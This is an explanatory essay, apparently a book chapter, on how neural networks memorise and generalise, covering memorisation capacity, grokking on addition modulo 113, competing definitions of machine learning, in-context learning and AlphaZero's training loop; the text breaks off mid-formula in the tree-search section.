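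If a sentence takes 40 bits to encode with the reference model and 15 with the model being tested, the tested model has memorised 25 bits of it. If the reference model needs no more bits than the tested model, the tested model has memorised nothing. Memorisation measured this way is called unintended memorisation, while whatever a model captures about the process that produces the data counts as generalisation. The measurement depends heavily on the choice of reference model, since a weak one would make ordinary knowledge of English look like memorised text.

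To measure how much a network can store, Morris and colleagues trained networks of the same design as GPT-2, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on larger and larger sets of random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048. Encoding a token therefore takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and encoding a sequence takes 704. No rule can reduce that number, so if a trained network can encode a training sequence in fewer bits, the difference is memorised information. The stored information grew with the data and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers for the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision did not go into storage.

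Other measurements give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, from models that learned invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, when they had to store random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) gives a lower bound of 2.0 for one adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. The figure evidently depends on what the network has to store and how long training lasts, but within each of the first three kinds of experiment, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

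The adapter experiments also contain a small example of generalising from noise. When trained on the largest set of random sequences, the adapter for one model stored no measurable part of any sequence. It still reduced the number of bits needed to encode random sequences it had never seen from 1,068 to about 840, because it had learned the overall statistics of random tokens, the only thing such data have in common.

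The capacity figure rules out a large model memorising most of its training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B could hold about 1.5 trillion bits. That is a tenth of a bit for each of its 15 trillion training tokens, whereas a token that a model predicts with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit to encode. But the same figure leaves enough room for many individual books. The 70-billion-parameter version could hold about 31 gigabytes, enough for more than 100,000 books the length of *The Great Gatsby* at one byte per character, if it stored nothing else. Both calculations assume that a figure from networks with at most 20 million parameters also holds for models thousands of times larger.

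When Morris and colleagues switched from random tokens to text from the web, the models first memorised as much as they could. Their predictions on unseen text got worse just before the data exceeded their capacity. Beyond that point, the models stored less about individual passages and got better at predicting unseen text. Researchers call this pattern double descent. Morris and colleagues mention one theory that a network without room for separate examples has to share information between them, and that the shared information helps with new cases.

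Morris and colleagues also tried to extract training passages from these models. Models trained on enough text completed training passages word for word no more often than passages they had never seen, so all the successes came from good prediction. They had carefully removed duplicates from their data, so this finding is compatible with the *Harry Potter* result if models memorise little of a passage that appears once in an enormous collection and much of one that appears many times.

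### Generalisation error and rare cases

The generalisation error of a system is the probability that it gets a new case wrong, when the new case comes from the same source as the training data. If D is that source, (x, y) a case with its correct answer and h the trained system, the generalisation error is

err(h) = P(h(x) ≠ y), with (x, y) drawn from D.

Nobody can compute the generalisation error exactly for photographs or text, so researchers estimate it from a test set. Some writers use "generalisation error" to mean the difference between the error on new cases and the error on the training data, which is better called the generalisation gap. A large gap is a sign of memorising, but Feldman's argument shows that it is not always a sign of poor learning, though many people take it as one.

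In an invented collection of bird photographs, 90% of the pictures show common species and 10% show rare species, each of which appears only once in the training data. New pictures have the same proportions. One network learns the common species with an error rate of 2% but does not learn the rare ones. It gets 11.8% wrong on both the training data and new data, so its gap is zero. A second network memorises the whole training set and makes no mistakes on it. On new pictures, it is as good as the first network at the common species, and having memorised the rare ones allows it to recognise 60% of those too, so it gets 5.8% of new cases wrong. Its gap is therefore larger, at 5.8 percentage points, although its generalisation error is about half that of the first network.

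Feldman points out that collections of images and text typically have a long tail, meaning many types of case that are each rare but add up to a substantial share. He argues that on such data a learner may have to memorise labels that look useless to get close to the lowest achievable error. A single odd example might be the only one of a rare type, or it might be mislabelled, and the learner has no way to distinguish the two. Memorising a mistake does little harm if few future cases resemble it, whereas ignoring a rare type means getting that type wrong every time.

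*SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, makes the same point about measurement. Training on a mislabelled example or a valuable rare one strongly affects the network's answer for that example, but only the valuable one also helps with a test case. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that memorising can reduce performance when many labels are wrong, and that it's unclear how far the theory's mathematical results apply to more typical datasets.

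Still, the argument is hard to reject for facts. No general rule gives a minor poet's birthday, so a model that has read it once must either store it or guess. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorising rare examples also helps a model with new cases that combine them. For instance, a model that has memorised the meanings of two unusual words, each from a single passage, might understand a sentence that contains both, even if nobody has put them together before. Evidence that a model has memorised something therefore doesn't show that it fails to generalise.

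### New cases and new kinds of case

Generalisation error covers only new cases from the same source as the training data. If a network has trained on random sums of two three-digit numbers, a sum of two other three-digit numbers is a new case of this kind. A sum of two ten-digit numbers is out-of-distribution, because it differs in kind from everything in the training data. A good score on new three-digit sums does not guarantee a good score on ten-digit sums. The network may have learned the school method of carrying digits, which works at any length, or a method that works only for three digits, and a test on three-digit sums cannot distinguish them.

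Memorising is easy to tell from generalising when a model is trained on sums, because the experimenter chooses the training data. It is much harder with a language model trained on a large part of the web. Someone impressed by a correct answer can say the question is new, and a critic can reply that the training data must contain something like it. Both are usually guessing, since few people can search the data. Researchers have therefore designed tests that alter familiar problems or use questions written after training ended. A later section describes these tests.

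### Networks that learn random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that neural networks can generalise even when they are large enough to memorise their training data. Until then, a common explanation of why they generalise was that they are too small to memorise it. This fitted the traditional view in statistics that a formula with too many adjustable numbers will fit chance details in its examples and fail on new ones.

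Researchers randomly relabelled a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, such as ships, frogs and trucks. One frog might now have the label "truck", and the next "ship". Ordinary image networks still learned to give the assigned label for practically every training picture. On new pictures they did no better than chance, one in ten, because random labels have no pattern that applies to new pictures. With the true labels, networks of the same design also fitted the training set and then classified most new pictures correctly.

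The capacity figures make the first result less surprising than it seemed at the time. A random label chosen from ten classes carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so 50,000 of them amount to roughly 166,000 bits. The networks had more than a million parameters each, so even at 0.78 bits per parameter, the lowest of the estimates above, they could store several times that much.

The comparison between the two results was new in 2017. The same design with the same training procedure memorised when the data had no pattern to learn and generalised when it did. A network's ability to memorise therefore does not show that it only memorises. Likewise, Llama 3.1 70B's nearly perfect copy of *Harry Potter* proves that it memorised that book but does not show how it handles a question that nobody has asked before.

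### Why every learner needs an inductive bias

If a network has room to memorise all its training data, something other than lack of room must explain why it sometimes finds a rule instead. Addition modulo 113 is a good task for studying this. It works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. The answer is the ordinary sum, minus 113 if that sum is 113 or more, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13.

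There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers. Suppose a learner sees the answers for 30% of them, about 3,830 pairs, and has to fill in the remaining 8,940 or so. The examples alone can't determine the missing answers. Each blank could hold any of 113 numbers, so the number of complete tables that agree with all the examples has more than 18,000 digits. Across those tables, each of the 113 possible answers appears equally often in any given blank. A learner that treated all the tables as equally likely would therefore have a 1 in 113 chance of filling a blank correctly, whatever it answered.

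To do better, a learner needs an inductive bias, which is a preference for some tables over others that fit the examples just as well. The bias helps only if it suits the problem. A learner biased towards smooth, regular tables would do badly on a table of random numbers. Mathematicians call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems, and they apply to people as much as to machines. A child who continues 2, 4, 6 with 8 also favours one rule over countless others that fit.

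An n-gram table has a very strict bias, because only an exact match counts as evidence. In a neural network, the bias comes from the arrangement of the layers, the shared weights and gradient descent, which reaches some solutions more easily than others. Developers can add to it with weight decay, a rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. People choose all of these, so no network learns from data alone. But these choices set general preferences, which is very different from supplying the answer. Weight decay, for example, does not give a network a method for adding numbers.

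### Grokking on addition modulo 113

Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer with weight decay on this problem. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that they never gave the model the rules of addition or a definition of the modulus. The model had only examples, in which the numbers 0 to 112 were arbitrary symbols.

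The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the other 70% stayed near chance (1 in 113, or about 0.9%). At that point it had only memorised its examples. Training continued on the same pairs, and after a long plateau, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the trained network was computing. It had turned addition into rotation, in three steps.

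1. Represent each number as an angle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a becomes the angle 360° × k × a / 113. The network stores the sine and cosine of the angle, not the angle itself.
2. Add the two angles with the school formula cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and its counterpart for the sine. Going past 360° brings the rotation back to its start, so the subtraction of 113 happens by itself.
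3. Give every possible answer c a score, cos(360° × k × (a + b − c) / 113). The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer.

For 55 + 71 with k = 1, the angles are 175.2° and 226.2°. They add up to 401.4°, which is a full turn plus 41.4°, the angle for 13. The answer 13 therefore scores 1, but its neighbour 14 scores 0.998, so slight errors in the calculation could reverse their order. The network deals with this by adding up the scores from several frequencies. The table shows this for k = 1 and k = 41, which are chosen here for illustration.

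| Possible answer | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 41 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −0.651 | 0.347 |
| 24 | 0.819 | 0.998 | 1.817 |

The number 14 is almost right at the first frequency and far off at the second, while 24 is far off at the first and almost right at the second. In total, 24 is still fairly close, but further frequencies would push it down too, because only the correct answer scores 1 at every frequency.

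To test whether the network uses the sines and cosines found in it, Nanda and colleagues measured the loss after removing every frequency except the few important ones, and again after removing only the important ones. Both measures changed steadily during the plateau, before the scores on unseen pairs jumped, so the general method was forming while the test results still looked like pure memorisation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorised answers acted as noise that drowned out the general method. The jump came in the last of three phases, when the network lost the memorised part.

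Weight decay explains why a network keeps changing after it already answers every training pair correctly. Storing answers takes more weight for every additional pair, while the rotation method takes the same amount for any number of pairs. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it favours the general method once there are enough examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, credits this explanation to Varma and colleagues, who used it to predict two effects and then confirmed both. In the first, which they called ungrokking, a network that has generalised can fall back to poor scores if training continues on too few examples. In the second, semi-grokking, a network may improve late and only partly when the number of examples is near the point where both methods need the same weight. The review also reports that Liu and colleagues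 could cause or prevent grokking by controlling the initial size of the parameters, and that they found grokking in tasks other than arithmetic.

Networks can learn different methods for the same task. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two that researchers have found in transformers trained on modular addition. One, the "Clock", resembles the way people read a clock. The other, the "Pizza", was unfamiliar to the researchers, though they could work out how it operates. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the solutions share one abstract algorithm.

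Morris and colleagues also use the word "grokking", but for the point at which a language model has filled its capacity and starts to generalise. The network in the addition experiment switched to the rotation method even though it had room for all its training pairs, as its perfect score on them during the plateau shows. Either a shortage of space or a penalty on large weights can push a network towards a general rule.

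*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding* describes the change as a move from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". Whether or not "understanding" is the right word, mirroring can't account for the change. The training data contained only pairs of numbers and their answers, not the rotation method, and the method gives correct results for thousands of pairs that the network had never seen. However, every number in those pairs had already appeared in training. The network has no input for the number 113 or above, and it could not add modulo 114 without further training.

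## What would count as learning

Nobody gave the network in the modulo 113 experiment its rotation method, but people wrote the training program and chose the data. Long before neural networks were common, people disagreed about whether a machine in that position had learned anything. Some definitions of learning cover almost any program that improves, while the strictest set conditions that most schoolchildren would not meet.

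### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In the longer extract in Libarynth's *the analytical engine*, she still expects the engine to influence science indirectly, because putting formulas into a form that suits the machine would show them in a new light.

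Alan Turing (1950), one of the founders of computer science, answered Lovelace in an essay on whether machines can think. He agreed that she had seen no evidence of a machine that originates anything, but argued that this did not show such a machine was impossible. To the objection that a machine never does anything really new, he replied that a person's original work may also have grown out of what they were taught. He also rejected the claim that a machine can never surprise us, because machines often surprised him. He thought this claim came from the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

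The same fallacy affects the claim that a system's output contains nothing beyond its training data. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine the best move in every position, yet no one knows most of those moves. A program that works some of them out gives people knowledge they did not have. A surprising move is only weak evidence that a program has done this, since the roll of a die is also hard to predict.

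Turing suggested writing a program that resembles a child's mind, with little built in, and then educating it. He compared this process to evolution, with changes to the program as mutations and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a suitable change instead of waiting for a lucky one.

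Turing argued that rewards and punishments could only be part of the education, because the information they give a pupil cannot exceed the number of them applied. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take a great many blows. The same limit applies when a language model learns from checks that pass or fail its answers. Each check conveys at most one bit, whereas a single token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can convey up to 15.6 bits. This helps explain why pretraining supplies most of what a language model contains.

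Turing also explained how a machine can learn even though its rules completely describe how it will behave. He said that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, and he compared the permanent ones to the Constitution of the United States. In a neural network, gradient descent stays the same while the parameters change. Lovelace's remark is therefore true of the training procedure, which people know how to order a machine to perform, but not of the rotation method, which Nanda and colleagues had to discover by examining the trained network.

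### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a program could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play checkers (draughts) better than the person who wrote it.

The program couldn't search every line of play to the end. Samuel estimated that this would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move and take 10²¹ centuries, even at three choices per billionth of a second. The program instead looked ahead a few moves and gave each position it reached a score:

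score = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Each f is a feature of the position, such as one side's lead in pieces, and each c is the weight given to that feature. The program assumed that its opponent would always choose the reply worst for the program, and worked backwards from the scores to the best move.

Samuel tried two ways of making the program improve. In one of them, rote learning, the program saved positions with their scores. Suppose it had scored a position by looking three moves ahead. If that position came up again at the end of another three-move search, the program could use the saved score and in effect look six moves ahead. So a growing lookup table made the program play better, which is a reason not to treat memorising as the opposite of learning.

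In the other method, which Samuel called generalisation, the program adjusted the numbers c and selected which features to use. The rote learner imitated master play in the opening and avoided obvious traps at the end, but its middle game was poor. The generalising program developed a good middle game but had weak openings.

Samuel gave the program the rules and a list of possible features, and told it that having more pieces is good. He noted that if he had told it the opposite, it would have become better and better at giving its pieces away. He refused to give it standard openings or other expert knowledge, and found that having it play against itself was especially useful early on. He could not have ordered the program to play as it did, because he did not know the right values of c. A critic can still say that the program only tuned a list of human ideas. That objection is harder to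 make against AlphaZero, which had no list of features.

### Improvement with experience

The best-known definition of machine learning comes from a 1997 textbook by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, and Kodelja (2019) quotes the definition in full in *Is Machine Learning Real Learning?* Under this definition, a program learns from experience E if E improves its performance at a class of tasks T, according to a performance measure P. In Mitchell's example, T is playing checkers, P is the ability to win, and E is practice games that the program plays against itself.

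This definition leaves out understanding and makes learning relative to a task. Before the modulo 113 network grokked, it had learned its training pairs but not addition modulo 113. People who argue about whether it "really learned" without naming the task may have different tasks in mind and not actually disagree.

A common objection is that the definition is too broad, since a program that only stores answers can satisfy it. Kodelja replies that people learn by rote too, and that if Samuel's rote learner really learned, more advanced programs do as well. But he also cites the philosopher D. W. Hamlyn, who held that even rote learning in humans requires some understanding of what is going on. Someone who agrees with Hamlyn can reject the comparison between human rote learning and a program's storage of answers.

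Mitchell's reference to experience excludes some cases that other definitions might allow. In *A Theory of Machine Learning*, Kim and Kang (2024) propose that a machine learns a function when it successfully computes that function. Taken literally, that would mean a pocket calculator has learned multiplication. By Mitchell's definition it has not, because its multiplication did not improve with experience.

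### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Mitchell's definition leaves out how much experience an improvement took. François Chollet, an AI researcher, made that central to a definition of intelligence, rather than learning, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), though he did not claim that his definition was the only correct one. He proposed that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the test differs from the practice. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

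Chollet wanted to separate intelligence from skill because developers can make a program skilled at a task by writing the solution into it or by supplying enormous amounts of data. He described a program that stores game situations with a good action for each, and responds to a new situation by looking up the most similar one. He argued that with unlimited data, this program could master any video game and still be useless for anything else. He thought the neural networks of 2019 were conceptually similar to it.

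The comparison has limits. Changing only one of the two numbers in a sum modulo 113 always changes the answer, so copying the answer from a neighbouring pair would always be wrong. Yet the network got almost all unseen pairs right. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ positions, and moving a single pawn can turn a win into a loss. Chollet's more general point still holds, because a high score at one game does not tell us how the player would do at another.

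He measured the difference between practice and test with a quantity called generalisation difficulty:

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

Sol is the shortest program that does well enough on the test, and TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice material. H(Sol) is the length of Sol in bits, while H(Sol | TrainSol) is the number of bits needed to produce a good enough program starting from TrainSol. If Sol is 1,000 bits long and producing a good enough program from TrainSol takes 400 bits, GD is 0.4. If TrainSol also passes the test, GD is zero.

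The core of Chollet's measure of intelligence is generalization difficulty divided by the sum of prior knowledge and experience. In an invented example, two systems master a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.4, and both have prior knowledge of 0.2. One needs experience of 0.2 and scores 0.4/(0.2 + 0.2) = 1. The other needs experience of 1.8 and scores 0.4/(0.2 + 1.8) = 0.2.

This measure leaves out how hard a solution is to find. The shortest program that fits a few thousand sums modulo 113 is almost certainly the rule for adding modulo 113, so the generalisation difficulty is close to zero. Yet the network found a general method only after a long plateau. The measure is also difficult to apply in practice, because no procedure can compute H for every program. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, raises a more basic doubt. One speaker accepts that acquiring skill efficiently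 is a sign of intelligence but does not believe that the concept of intelligence can be reduced to it.

### Understanding, computing and proving

Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, Shreya Banerjee and John Hummel set a much higher standard in *Do Machine-Learning Machines Learn?* (2018), and concluded that the machines do not learn. They took their standard from the mathematics class. In an example quoted by the technology magazine Information Age, a student comes home and says she has learned the factorial function, which multiplies the whole numbers from 1 to n (so 4! = 24), and a parent tests whether she has. According to Bringsjord and colleagues, an agent has really learned a function f on the natural numbers only if it meets three conditions.

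1. It understands the formal definition of f.
2. It can produce f(x) for every natural number x.
3. It can prove that these values are correct.

The first condition does not fit most of what people learn. Children learn to recognise faces, which nobody has formally defined, and they learn to add long before they see a definition of addition. Bringsjord and colleagues restricted the conditions to the formal sciences, where they are more natural, but even there, people disagree about what understanding requires. Freeborn (2026) proposes in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that a system understands some property of a thing if it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, is reliably connected to the thing and supports good predictions. The modulo 113 network would plausibly qualify, even without a formal definition. Freeborn thinks deep learning systems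 often achieve such understanding, but calls it "fractured" because it falls short of the scientific ideal, partly by doing little to unify what the system knows.

Nobody can literally meet the second condition, because the factorial of a 100-digit number has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. The condition must therefore mean having a method that would work with unlimited time and paper. The modulo 113 network fails even then, because it has no input for larger numbers. A language model that writes a correct program for the factorial is harder to judge. The program works for every n, but the model might make mistakes if it carried out the steps itself, much as a student who knows the method sometimes slips.

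The third condition excludes many people, including most of those who can do long division. Bringsjord and colleagues defended it by pointing out that textbooks ask for proofs to check that students have understood. Their example was a proof that 4x − 5 approaches 7 as x approaches 3. They asked what machine-learning system could give one, and in 2018 the obvious answer was none. The proof is short. The difference between 4x − 5 and 7 is 4(x − 3), so for any positive ε, keeping x within ε/4 of 3 keeps the difference smaller than ε. Language models in 2026 can write such proofs. They may be reproducing a proof that appeared many times in their training data, as a student may recite a familiar one, but the answer is no longer obvious.

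In *Learning Ex Nihilo* (2019), Bringsjord and Govindarajulu gave a more general standard, that genuine learning has to produce knowledge. They define knowledge as a true belief for which the learner can state a good justification, and say that most of what people call learning in AI fails this standard. But the standard doesn't fit skills, because someone who learns to swim gains an ability and may have no belief about swimming that she could justify.

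Kodelja's main objection is that Bringsjord and colleagues use "real learning" to mean the highest form of human learning, and machines lacking that doesn't mean they don't learn at all. The same standard would exclude a dog that learns to sit. This weakens their accusation, quoted in Information Age, that AI researchers trample ordinary language, since ordinary speakers say that dogs and toddlers learn.

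Bringsjord and colleagues also said that learning to write fiction means producing stories, learning from people's reactions and trying again, and that this was hard to imagine even in future machine learning. Preference alignment now provides such a loop, whatever the quality of the stories.

### Passing on knowledge and finding things out

In a 2023 paper with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argued that language models are a cultural technology, like writing, libraries and internet search. Such technologies pass on what people have already found out. Children also learn from others, but they test their ideas against the world, which lets them discover things nobody has told them.

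One of their experiments asked people and language models to solve a problem without the usual tool. To draw a circle without a compass, for example, they could choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate a ruler with a compass, but the teapot has a round base that can be traced. Children and adults usually chose the useful object. The language models did so less often, and some did much worse than others. The experiment tested models from 2023, and the paper's title describes what children can do that such models cannot "(yet)".

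The contrast between transmission and exploration usefully distinguishes two kinds of learning. A student who reads Euclid learns geometry, although she only receives what others found out. The view that language models transmit rather than explore is therefore best taken as a claim about what kind of learning they do.

That claim fits pretraining much better than reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a model's score can depend on what happens when the program it wrote is run. Samuel's program and AlphaZero also found things out by trying moves, though only within a board game. A defender of Gopnik's view can answer that developers choose the tasks and the checks, whereas a child decides what to investigate. That is a real difference, though developers can build systems that choose their own experiments.

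### Models with fixed weights

Another objection is that a language model in use cannot learn because its weights no longer change. If a user corrects it today, the same model may make the same mistake tomorrow. The weights are indeed fixed, but whether a system is still learning is a separate question from whether it has learned. AlphaZero's network did not improve during its 100 games against Stockfish either. Chollet distinguishes the two by calling the network together with its training algorithm an "intelligent system" and the trained network it produces a "skill program", a frozen record of the skill acquired so far.

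A language model can also adapt during a conversation through in-context learning. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes this as an inner loop, in which the model adapts its internal activity to the examples in the prompt, and ordinary training as the outer loop. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) points out that nobody specifies the inner loop's procedure, which exists only implicitly in the parameters that the outer loop produced.

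Suppose a prompt contains the examples 3 → 10, 5 → 16 and 2 → 7, and the model must complete 8 →. Assume for simplicity that training left it with two possible rules, "add 7" with a probability of 0.9 and "triple and add 1" with a probability of 0.1. Each rule gives its own answer a probability of 0.99 and any other answer in the examples 0.01. The model can weigh the rules with Bayes' theorem, which multiplies each rule's starting probability by the probability it gives to the examples.

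| Examples read | Probability of "add 7" | Probability of "triple and add 1" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 3 → 10 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 3 → 10, 5 → 16 | 0.083 | 0.917 |
| All three | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The model can now answer 25 with confidence, although no weight has changed. But it already had both rules, so a sceptic can say that it only picked one. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that if the pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks, then under mild assumptions a model can efficiently pick up one of them from examples. They conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying the task than learning it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls in-context learning an exciting new type of learning, yet explains it as activating knowledge that the parameters already contain.

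Some cases are clearly identification. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) gives the example of a few English sentences with their Spanish translations, which make a model translate but could not teach it Spanish. It also reports that models seem capable of "real learning" from a prompt, because they infer functions from a continuous range or a huge number of combinations, rather than from a fixed list of skills. Identification and learning differ only in degree. Choosing between two rules looks like recognition, but finding the slope and height of a line that fits some points also selects one member of a known family, and statistics textbooks count that as learning from data.

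In-context learning is lost when the conversation ends, unless a program saves notes and puts them into a later prompt. Mitchell's definition does not require the improvement to last, but ordinary usage often does, since most people distinguish learning a phone number from keeping it in mind while they dial.

Continual learning would make the changes last by updating the weights during use. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on new material can damage its older abilities because its tasks share weights. Chatbot developers in 2026 still mostly change the weights when they release a new version, but some experimental designs, including Google's Titans, update some parameters while the model reads. *Nested Learning* (2025) goes further and treats training and in-context learning as similar processes at different speeds. It uses "in-context learning" for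 any ability to adapt to and learn from a given context. Such designs show that fixed weights are an engineering choice, not an essential feature of language models. It is much less certain whether these designs can keep learning for months without losing older abilities.

### The same cases under each definition

The table applies four standards to the same cases: Mitchell's, Chollet's, Bringsjord and colleagues', and the one implied by Gopnik's contrast. Chollet's standard is a matter of degree, so its column describes how efficiently each case acquires skill.

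| Case | Improves with experience (Mitchell) | Acquires skill efficiently (Chollet) | Understands, computes and proves (Bringsjord) | Finds out by exploring (Gopnik) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table that a programmer filled in | No | Acquires none | No | No |
| Student who crams answers | Yes, on those questions | Poorly, if nothing carries over | No | No |
| Ordinary thermostat | No | Acquires none | No | No |
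| Natural selection | Yes, if a population can count as a learner | Wide range, but very slow | No | Partly: it tries variants but has no ideas to test |
| Self-taught game program | Yes | Depends on how much practice it needs | No | Yes, within the game |
| Language model with fixed weights | Yes in training, and in use when examples help | Disputed, since training takes so much text | Disputed | Little in pretraining, more when a check scores its attempts |

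A thermostat reacts to the room's temperature without getting better at it. One that adjusted its timing after measuring how quickly the house warms up would meet Mitchell's definition of learning. Natural selection is harder to classify. Chollet remarks that evolution fits broadly accepted definitions of intelligence, and that people refuse to call it intelligent because it is not human-like enough. Evolution also shows that a process can produce new and useful things without any understanding of them.

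Many of the disagreements in the table are about what "learn" means. Mitchell and Bringsjord could watch Samuel's program improve, agree about every game and still differ on whether to say that it learned. Whether cramming counts as learning, and whether learning has to last beyond a conversation, are also questions about usage. No experiment on a machine will settle them, though people may have good reasons to prefer one usage. A school that wants its pupils to prove theorems, for example, should not be satisfied with correct answers alone.

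Other disagreements are about facts. A child hears something like 100 million words by early adolescence, and Llama 3.1 405B was trained on over 100,000 times as much language. That supports Chollet's complaint about skill gained through large amounts of training data, although the comparison is rough, because a child also sees and touches things and inherits the results of evolution, and the model covers far more subjects. It is also a question of fact whether a model can extend a method beyond the cases in its training data, or prove a theorem whose proof was not in that data. Anyone who says that language models do not learn should be able to say which of these findings, if any, would change their mind.

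## How AlphaZero was trained and what it was given

Board games provide the clearest evidence that a machine-learning system can acquire a skill without human examples. DeepMind first built AlphaGo, which trained on human games, then AlphaGo Zero, which did not, and finally AlphaZero, which applied the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go. Each step removed something that a sceptic could credit for the previous result.

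### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Go is an East Asian game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so a program can't look far ahead by trying every move. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained AlphaGo to imitate people. They trained a network on 30 million positions from games on an online server to predict the human player's move, which it did correctly in 57% of new positions. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, while gradient descent made the winning side's moves more likely. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the one that only imitated people.

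AlphaGo also needed a network to estimate who was winning. When Silver and colleagues trained one on human games, it memorised the games' results. Consecutive positions in a game differ by one stone but share a result, so the network could identify the game from a position and output its winner. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. When they trained on 30 million self-play positions, each from a different game, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

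AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016, a later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that experts had expected such a result to take at least ten more years. Some people credited the human games AlphaGo had trained on. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, argued that AlphaGo was not true artificial intelligence because it relied on supervised learning, or training on examples that come with the right answers. A sceptic could also say that AlphaGo had merely applied ordinary human skill more consistently than a human can.

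AlphaGo Zero was trained without the human games that earlier versions had learned from. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how it started from random parameters and trained only on games against itself. After 36 hours, it overtook the version that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0, using four of Google's AI chips against its opponent's 48.

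The researchers also trained a second network of the same design to predict strong human players' moves. It predicted professionals' moves and the winners of their games better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. Another AlphaGo Zero, with a larger network and 40 days of training, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used the same algorithm but started from human games and had human-designed input features. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who wrote that the result suggests reinforcement learning can do much better than reliance on human expertise. That result comes from Go, where the rules give every game an exact score.

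AlphaGo Zero used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing important, and trained on all eight versions of each position. Silver and colleagues dropped this from AlphaZero because chess has no such symmetry. They trained a separate network for each game but kept the same settings, apart from the amount of random exploration. They thought the network's design suited chess less well than Go, since pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the whole board at once. AlphaZero's results in chess count against the objection that the method worked only because its designers had fitted it to Go.

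### The training loop

AlphaZero's training repeats five steps.

1. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, written p, and a number v between −1 and 1, which estimates the result for the player whose turn it is.
2. A tree search uses p and v to look ahead and returns improved move probabilities, written π.
3. The program draws a move according to π and plays it, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends.
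4. The rules give the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1. The program stores each position with its π and with z from the point of view of the player whose turn it was.
5. Gradient descent moves p towards π and v towards z, and the program plays its next games with the new parameters.

The loss in the last step is

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. In the second, π·log p is the sum, over all moves, of each move's π times the logarithm of its p. The third penalizes large parameters, a form of the weight decay that helped the modulo 113 network find its general method.

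The method of looking ahead is called Monte Carlo tree search. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before every move. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves through a growing tree of positions until it reaches one that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates this position, and the program adds the value to the running average for every move on the path. If the game has ended there, the rules supply the value instead. At each position along the way, the simulation takes the move with the highest

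Q + C × P × √T / (1 + N)

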